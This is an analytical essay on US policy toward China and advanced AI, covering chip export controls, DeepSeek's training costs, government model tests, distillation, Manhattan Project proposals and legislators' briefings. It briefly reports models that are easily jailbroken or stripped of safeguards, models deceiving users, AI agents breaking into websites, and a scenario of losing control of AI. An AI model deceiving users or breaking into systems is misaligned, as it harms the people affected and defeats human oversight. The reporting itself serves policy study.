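The US government used training compute to hold back China before regulators wrote it into safety laws. In October 2022, a year before President Biden's order on AI, it restricted the chips that Chinese companies could buy to train models. China kept spending heavily on its own chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a strong model built on an earlier one that it had apparently trained for $5.6 million. Investors and politicians drew large conclusions from that number, but few seem to have checked what it covered.

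### How a finding about compute reached the White House

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, calculated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Two years later Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error L falls with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11 per cent, because it multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. This gain is modest, but it held over many orders of magnitude, and anyone with enough chips could achieve it.

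The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought such findings to Washington. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy. Ben Buchanan, one of its researchers, argued in 2020 that export controls were far better suited to compute than to data or algorithms, which can be shared as files. His colleague Saif Khan traced the chip supply chain and found that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made nearly all the essential equipment. In March 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. Buchanan, Khan and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, all took White House jobs that year.

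The path from research to policy is unusually clear here because some of the same people were involved in both. But the research alone doesn't explain the policy. Washington had already cut Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, off from many American suppliers in 2019, for reasons that had little to do with training models. The research gave officials who already wanted to constrain Chinese technology a good argument about where to apply restrictions. Karnofsky feared that governments were too inclined to compete, yet CSET taught officials largely about the inputs to AI, and they used that knowledge to compete.

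Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the aim in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the old policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead, but for technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Kaplan's result supports the view that more chips help, but it doesn't show how large a lead is enough, and Sullivan set no upper limit. A Chinese official who read the speech could not have worked out what restraint, if any, would persuade Washington to stop.

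### The chip limits of October 2022

Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the controls. It explained that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. It did not give the danger that developers might lose control of AI as a reason.

A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to have a processing score of at least 4,800, where

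score = trillions of operations a second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

The data-exchange condition suggests that somebody had explained training to the officials who wrote the rule. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results, and slow connections leave fast chips idle. But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. The H800 scored about 15,800 on computing performance, more than three times the limit. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange condition, which blocked both chips,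 but by then Chinese developers had had a year to buy them.

The officials understood training well enough to choose the right thing to restrict, but they did not anticipate how easily a manufacturer could redesign a chip to get around the rule. The controls also covered the machines that make advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. These restrictions required little knowledge of AI and may have mattered more in the long run.

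### China's spending before and after the controls

China's AI ambitions predate the controls. In July 2017 its government published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two months earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the world's top Go player at a match in China, and some observers have compared the effect on Beijing to Sputnik's effect on Washington. The plan set targets for the size of the industry but no budget. Much of the money came through a series of state chip funds.

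| Date | Measure | Amount in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First state chip fund | 139 billion |
| 2017 | National AI plan | Target of 1 trillion for the core AI industry's output by 2030 |
| 2019 | Second state chip fund | 204 billion |
| May 2024 | Third state chip fund | 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) |
| January 2025 | State AI investment fund | 60 billion |
| March 2025 | State venture capital fund for AI and other technologies | 1 trillion planned over 20 years |

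Beijing launched its chip funds five years apart, so it would probably have launched the third in about 2024 whatever the United States did. The second fund was 47 per cent larger than the first. If the third had been larger than the second by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so by this estimate the controls account for 44 billion, or about an eighth of the third fund. The estimate is crude because it projects a trend from two funds, and American action against Huawei may already have enlarged the second.

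The controls probably did more to change who bought Chinese chips. Before 2022 China's technology companies preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better, and subsidies had done little to change that. The controls gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers who had no alternative. In 2025 Chinese regulators added to the pressure to buy domestic chips by discouraging companies from buying even the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

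China also retaliated in December 2024, banning exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, to the United States the day after Washington tightened its controls again. This comes close to the evidence that would support the race prediction, since officials used what they knew about training to restrict trade and a rival responded. But the response made an existing contest more bitter.

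### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. In December 2024 it published a model called V3 with a detailed technical report, which gave the training time on H800 chips:

- 2,664,000 chip-hours for pre-training
- 119,000 chip-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle
- 5,000 chip-hours for post-training

The total is 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

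Some commentators suspected that DeepSeek had invented the figure, but it is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Spread over the pre-training hours, this comes to about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly 35 per cent of an H800's maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal. The engineers worked hard to reach that rate despite the slow connections between chips, for example by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. They also saved a great deal of chip time by using few parameters per token and doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers.

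The figure left out most of the cost of gaining the ability to train such a model. DeepSeek stated plainly in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at roughly $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost a total of $1.6 billion.

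It is fairer to compare the cost of this single run with that of another training run than with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending each year on data centres, as many people did. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, wrote that January that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. He considered V3's cost in line with the normal fall in training costs. Amodei runs a competitor and favours strict chip controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but the calculation above gives no sign of a hidden breakthrough either.

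### How investors and politicians read it

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month, but R1 and its popular app drew attention to it, the kind of effect Bostrom had in mind when he defined attention hazards.

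Investors who sold Nvidia seem to have reasoned that cheap training would reduce demand for chips, but demand rose. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend 75 per cent more in 2026. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Some took R1 as proof that the chip controls had failed, and others as proof that they needed tightening.

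One reply to the race argument is that poor understanding can feed a race just as well as good understanding. In the public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is 1 and the leader sees a gap of 0.6, it chooses safety of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If a misread news story convinces the leader that the gap is only 0.3, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 per cent. A competent briefing on what the $5.6 million covered would have reduced the risk.

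Events in Washington only modestly support this reply. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out. The next day he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and two days after that he signed an order to remove barriers to AI development. These actions all came before the panic, so DeepSeek cannot have caused them. The measures that followed mostly restricted Chinese products. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices, and members of Congress proposed a federal ban.

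In April 2025 the administration also began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 revision. The decision reflected a better understanding of the technology than the market panic had. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, which suits reasoning models because they use so much of their computation while answering. The administration reversed the decision in July.

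DeepSeek probably had more influence on how people argued. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), an essay by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, collects examples of politicians and lobbyists who cited a race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly, including supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. But many of them would have opposed regulation anyway, so it is hard to tell how many minds R1 changed.

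### What government tests found about Chinese models

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing unit, to evaluate Chinese models. Its first results on DeepSeek came out that September in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which reported that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. The DeepSeek models were also far easier to hijack or jailbreak, and they repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's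 models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

If Karnofsky was right that better intelligence can prevent premature racing, evidence that a rival was behind should have removed a reason to hurry. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used that evidence to warn that relying on DeepSeek was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The warning was fair on security grounds, but nobody in the administration appears to have treated the gap as time American developers could use to take precautions.

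CAISI works for a department that also promotes American technology abroad, so its choice of tests matters. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 and called it the most capable Chinese model so far. Two of the nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on. These are some of the scores that NIST published:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
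| PortBench (software, private questions) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, private questions) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's model scored more than 30 points below GPT-5.5 on the private tests, although its science and mathematics scores alone would suggest that it had almost caught up. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to well-known tests, or the private tests may be harder and leave more room for a gap to show. Either way, a government can learn more about a rival's progress by running its own tests than by reading company announcements.

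The findings can become outdated quickly, though. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their tests included ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Two months later an American developer reported that a new model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

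### The distillation dispute and the House report

American companies say Chinese developers keep up with fewer chips by distilling American models. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this to its models on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax.

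If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which V3 trained. Distillation on that scale cannot replace pre-training, which still takes a large number of chips. It could matter much more in post-training, which needs far fewer examples.

DeepSeek has denied deliberately training V3 on OpenAI's outputs. It said in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that the web pages it used contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Chinese and US companies also copy each other. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's openly available Llama models, while Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

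Anthropic argues that Chinese progress looks like evidence against chip controls only to people who don't know how much of it came from distillation. But if a company can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it questions, chip controls can't protect all of an American lead. Developers have responded to distillation by watching accounts more closely and hiding more of their models' reasoning. Both measures make copying harder, but hiding the reasoning also leaves outside researchers with less to study.

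In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. They found that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as American ones. They also described distillation as theft and concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind American ones in cybersecurity.

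Much of this knowledge is about hazards. For example, the committees warned that a user could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars in compute. They also described attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the intruder used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

The committees' recommendations mix oversight with competition. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists proposals to test Chinese models systematically, require an inventory of the AI components in a product, and bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. But the committees' report puts "Build the American Alternative" ahead of all these, because the committees were worried mainly about who had built the models. Open-weight American models would have many of the same hazards, since users can remove their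 safeguards too.

Politicians in both parties commonly describe AI as a competition. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, legislators from both parties supported keeping America's lead in AI, and Republican senator Jim Banks said that no contest mattered more for the country's future than beating China in AI, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026).

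### Where chip controls stand in late 2026

Since 2025 the controls have loosened and then tightened again, while the relationship between compute and capability has changed much less. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the new limit was a processing score of 21,000, with a separate limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

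Bloomberg reported in *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them. If the 25 per cent charge applied to all those sales, the US government's share would be about $600 million. The government had a financial interest in supplying a competitor it wanted to slow down.

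Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop them from training advanced models on rented chips. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, as an executive order now requires.

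"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, or about 758 H200 chips (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be well over the limit, at about 32 million. But an H200 calculates as fast as an H800, so 758 of them could provide V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months. The rule would seriously hinder a Chinese company trying to train a frontier model on rented chips, but it would not stop one from training a model like V3, which caused alarm less than two years earlier.

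The government's own expertise may have had little influence on this rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. Specialists may well have advised on the details, but the agency with the most experience of chip controls was not in charge.

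The immediate pressure came from a scandal in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The company later reinstated him. Legislators were also asking how smuggled Nvidia chips had reached China. On 13 November, two days before the Bureau released the new rule, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the Speaker of the House said there was a growing consensus on limiting exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to attach three export bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed it.

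In 2022, officials acted on a finding about AI training. In 2025 and 2026, a summit, a share of the revenue and a scandal influenced policy more than that finding did, although everyone involved still knew that compute mattered. Technical knowledge can help explain why Washington chose to restrict chips, but it explains little about when Washington loosened or tightened the controls.

### Buying time and entrenching rivalry

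In an April 2025 essay, Amodei argued for chip controls on safety grounds. If democracies have a clear lead, he wrote, they can use part of it to learn how their AI models work before building more powerful ones. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, since in it a leader who can see a larger gap chooses more safety.

The controls seem to have constrained Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. However, the lead that the controls protect is probably short. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but Arbel and Tokson point out that the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Soviet government similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked.

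Arbel and Tokson's argument against the idea of a race in general also counts against the controls. They argue that a state's defensive measures look aggressive to its rival, whose response then seems to confirm that the race was real. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who regard the Nvidia scandal as a pretext and expect American pressure to speed up China's move to its own chips. A state newspaper would be expected to publish that view, but the gallium ban and the captive market for Huawei's chips are consistent with it. Arbel and Tokson do accept that leads in chip design and chipmaking equipment can last much longer than leads in algorithms, so the controls at least target the part of AI where a lead is hardest to copy.

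Both verdicts could be right, because a policy can slow a rival and also make it more hostile. The evidence so far suggests that the rivalry would exist without the controls, but that they have deepened it while gaining the United States perhaps several months. Those months reduce danger only if American developers use them to take precautions, which the government has not encouraged. According to Arbel and Tokson, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth justified putting AI into various military systems by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

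## What US officials and legislators did after warnings about advanced AI

Since 2024, American officials have heard warnings that developers may soon build AI that is more capable than people and may be unable to control it. This claim is more alarming than the finding about compute that led to the chip controls. Some people giving these warnings want the government to slow development, and others want the government to build such AI first. Officials who ran departments mostly treated the issue as one of national strength. Legislators, who write laws but don't run programmes, were more divided.

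### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligence before he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He estimated that training compute and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about 3.2-fold (10^0.5) a year, which together gave developers about ten times as much effective compute every year. He extended the trend and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. He also warned that nobody knew how to control such a system reliably, and that AI companies guarded their work so poorly that China could steal it. He expected the US government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should.

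Prominent readers of Aschenbrenner's essays included Ivanka Trump, who recommended them publicly that September. Their effect on policy is harder to trace. Six weeks after they appeared, The Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and to review burdensome AI rules. The timing suggests the essays may have influenced the draft, but the Manhattan Project comparison was already common. The economist Samuel Hammond, for example, had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in 2023. No public money can be traced to the essays. Aschenbrenner's influence on investors is much better documented than his influence on officials, as he started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

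In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It wanted Congress to fund long contracts for AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their orders the highest priority for supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the Commission's long report contained hardly any evidence of this. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still think that China does not appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

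The Commission's job is to study the security effects of economic ties with China, so its members unsurprisingly saw AGI as a contest with China. Congress has not funded the programme they proposed.

JD Vance is the clearest case of a senior official reading a warning, because he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published that April, is a detailed scenario in which an American company uses AI to automate its own research. China steals one of the company's models, and American officials keep going because they fear losing their lead. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which the company slows down for long enough to regain control. Vance told Douthat that he worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether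 the United States could pause if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance had taken the competitive side before the scenario came out, so his response is weaker evidence for the race argument than it first appears. At a Paris summit that February, he warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. *AI 2027* seems to have given him a new worry without changing his position, and his remarks committed no money. The administration's AI Action Plan that July, *Winning the Race*, did support research on understanding and controlling models, but any link to Vance's reading is guesswork.

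### The Genesis Mission and its budget

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, to connect their supercomputers with the government's scientific data. The department would train AI models for science on the combined system and use them to propose and run experiments, some in robotic laboratories. It had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show that the system could work on one of them.

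This project differs from what Aschenbrenner and the Commission wanted. It aims to speed up research in fields such as fusion and materials, and it leaves private companies free to develop general-purpose models. The plan grew out of proposals for large AI programmes that the national laboratories had been making since about 2020. In 2024, under President Biden, the department published a similar plan called FASST. The warnings about AGI may have made the Manhattan Project comparison more attractive, but the laboratories would have wanted the computers anyway.

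The order provided no new money. Four months earlier, Congress had set aside $150 million for AI models at the department. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investment under the mission's name, which probably includes some of the $150 million, and in March 2026 it invited bids for a further $293 million. Senators had proposed $2.4 billion a year for FASST. Belfield estimated that an AI crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost $84 billion a year, and the two Genesis announcements together come to less than 1 per cent of that.

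So far, US officials have talked about a Manhattan Project for AI far more readily than they have funded one. This is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, that officials who understand what AI can do will spend heavily on it. But it is weak evidence that the warnings did no harm, because companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government could speed up a race cheaply by removing rules and easing permits for data centres.

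### Two arguments against racing

A month after the Commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for a race to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a rival that sees the United States nearing superintelligence has reason to attack before the United States achieves it. A system strong enough to defeat a great power might also be strong enough to escape the control of makers rushing to build it. If they did control it, whoever gave the orders might no longer need to answer to courts or voters.

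Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state values restraint by both sides at 3, a race by both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risks of war and loss of control reduce that value to 2, the state is in a trust dilemma, where it prefers restraint as long as its rival is also restrained and races only if it expects its rival to race.

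The outcome depends on that one number, and officials can lower it by learning about AI's hazards. An official who believes that AI will be powerful but manageable will put it nearer 4. Vance's answer to Douthat fits a trust dilemma, since doubt about China stopped him from endorsing a pause. Persuading such an official that AI is dangerous achieves little unless he can also find out what China is doing.

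The argument works best against people who hold the strongest beliefs about superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage can reject the argument and still want to race, because a rival would have less reason to start a war over that advantage.

Abiri, a law professor, argues that politicians and companies use the idea of a race to justify removing safeguards, a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts, for the sake of argument, that states are competing, but disputes that deregulation would make a country safer. To do so, it would have to produce a lasting lead, speed up innovation, and improve national security on balance. Abiri thinks it does none of these, because AI methods spread within months, clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and weaker oversight makes it easier for others to use AI for cyberattacks or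 biological weapons.

His evidence for the first point is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The figures come from a public ranking based on users' votes, and CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek later showed much larger gaps. His second point relies heavily on research about environmental rules, which may not apply to AI. His claim about how politicians use the argument is better supported. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws relied on the argument, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

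If Abiri is right, talk of an AI race can spread without officials learning anything about AI. A legislator who opposes regulation for other reasons can simply cite competition with China. That weakens the claim that knowledge causes races, but it also means better briefings might not change what such a legislator says.

### An experiment on state legislators

The best evidence on what gets legislators' attention comes from a field experiment that the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff describe in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, with about 1,200 offices per message.

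Each message told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, simply described the think tank. Each also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff's summary (2024) gives two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom police had misidentified with facial recognition. Every message also invited its recipient to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

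The researchers measured engagement by recording whether anyone in the office clicked on a link for more material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These increases are relative, so for every 100 offices that responded to the plain message, about 134 out of an equal number responded to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat stories and expert information as equally effective because the difference is small.

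Legislators in both parties engaged as much with the ethics message as with the competition message. If politicians were strongly drawn to competition, as Karnofsky feared, the competition message would probably have received more clicks. But state legislators are less likely to feel that pull, because they have no army or foreign policy. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT made AI a daily subject in politics, and AI policy may have become more partisan since then. Daniel Schiff and others later examined that question in a survey of 129 legislators in 44 states.

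The experiment measured engagement through clicks, not legislators' opinions, votes or bills, and in many offices an aide probably opened the email. It shows that a good story gets an office to look at AI about as well as a fact sheet does. What the office does next depends on what it learns and who else contacts it.

Offices engaged more with both kinds of message in states with well-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. This is a problem for anyone who wants to educate legislators, because the offices with the fewest staff have the most to learn and are the hardest to reach.

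### What a campaign group reports from its briefings

ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meets politicians to explain the danger and ask them to sign a public statement. The most detailed account of these meetings comes from Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the British briefings. She was reporting on her own campaign, chose what to count, and met only politicians who had agreed to a meeting.

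García Martínez estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80 to 85 per cent of the politicians knew only a little about AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on local problems. One in three of those she briefed signed a statement that cites the risk of human extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Some members and parliamentary staff who saw the statement early on had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

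By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. About 42 per cent were with members of the Commons, 35 per cent with members of the Lords, and the rest with politicians in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. More than 100 politicians supported the campaign by then. The first ten or so were the hardest to recruit. It became easier after 40 or 50 had signed, when supporters began introducing their colleagues.

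As part of the pitch, García Martínez tells politicians that AI is "grown, not built", because engineers do not write a model's abilities line by line. Many were surprised to hear that when a model deceives its users, no engineer programmed it to. The politicians who heard this explanation of training moved towards regulation, as expected under the oversight argument.

But they received it from someone who wanted regulation and had a statement ready for them to sign. A lobbyist for a data centre company could explain the same facts and ask for cheaper electricity. García Martínez also acknowledges other causes, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress.

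A later assessment of the campaign, co-written by lgonza, a member of a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, counts 125 signatories by May 2026 and a sign-up rate of almost half. It also lists two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. None of this had yet changed the law. The assessment also reports that AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers over roughly the same period, while ControlAI had about one. At the main technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one.

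So the campaign was mostly persuading backbenchers, while companies were talking to the ministers who control budgets. If both groups keep acting on what they hear, ministers will invest in AI even as Parliament worries about it.

The American campaign is newer. ControlAI says that it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. That figure counts members and staff together. lgonza gives a more precise count of 18 members and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months. Eighteen members is a little over 3 per cent of Congress. García Martínez quotes another advocate whose visits suggest that some offices needed very basic explanations. One member of the House did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works, and the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

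Members of Congress who discuss AI have different fears about it. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic fakes. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill an enemy, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). McGuire saw this as a military weakness, but a safety researcher might see a system's refusal of some orders as a sign of successful training.

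### The September alarm

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had just left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

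Coxon's post contained almost no technical information. The heads of the leading AI companies had already signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023, and Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about the threat for years. Attention to the risk increased, and in this case it mainly led to demands for restraint, not the misuse that Bostrom feared.

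The alarm also revived a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a year earlier, in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to test advanced models and would bar developers from releasing a model without taking part. The two senators now pressed their leaders for a vote. They cited recent incidents in which AI agents broke into public websites, and said that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

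Their argument is about danger, but the bill could also allow something closer to a state project. It asks the department to propose options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The department, which runs the Genesis Mission, would also test models, so the same officials might learn both how dangerous a model was and how useful it could be. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that looks too high after Anthropic's recent disclosure.

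Hawley also sent OpenAI 16 questions about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This is traditional oversight, in which a senator learns of an accident and demands the facts.

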